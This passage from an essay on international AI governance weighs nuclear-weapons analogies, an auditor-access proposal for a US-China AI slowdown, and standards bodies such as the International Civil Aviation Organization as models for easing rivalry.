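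Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage of this kind, but call the idea ambiguous and unproven. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether AI progress has a threshold, which the history of nuclear weapons cannot settle. But if leaders in Washington or Beijing believe a threshold is near, they will fear each other much as rivals did in the 1940s.

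A more recent AI Frontiers article, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argues instead that the United States and China could limit AI by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies, without controlling any ingredient or inventing new monitoring technology. This approach doesn't require an equivalent to uranium, but it depends on each government admitting the other's auditors to its most valuable companies and on there being no secret laboratories.

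Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely used technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, or on the UN's law of the sea. They worry that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time and energy from more practical solutions. Their preference is close to the certification plan by Trager and colleagues, also modeled on civil aviation, so the two sides disagree less about institutions than about analogies.

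Standards bodies are easier to join because they require less of their members, but they have done only a modest amount to ease tension between rivals. The Soviet Union stayed out of the International Civil Aviation Organization for more than twenty years, joining in 1970 as relations with the West were beginning to improve. Membership made flying between the blocs safer and simpler, but both sides continued to build missiles.
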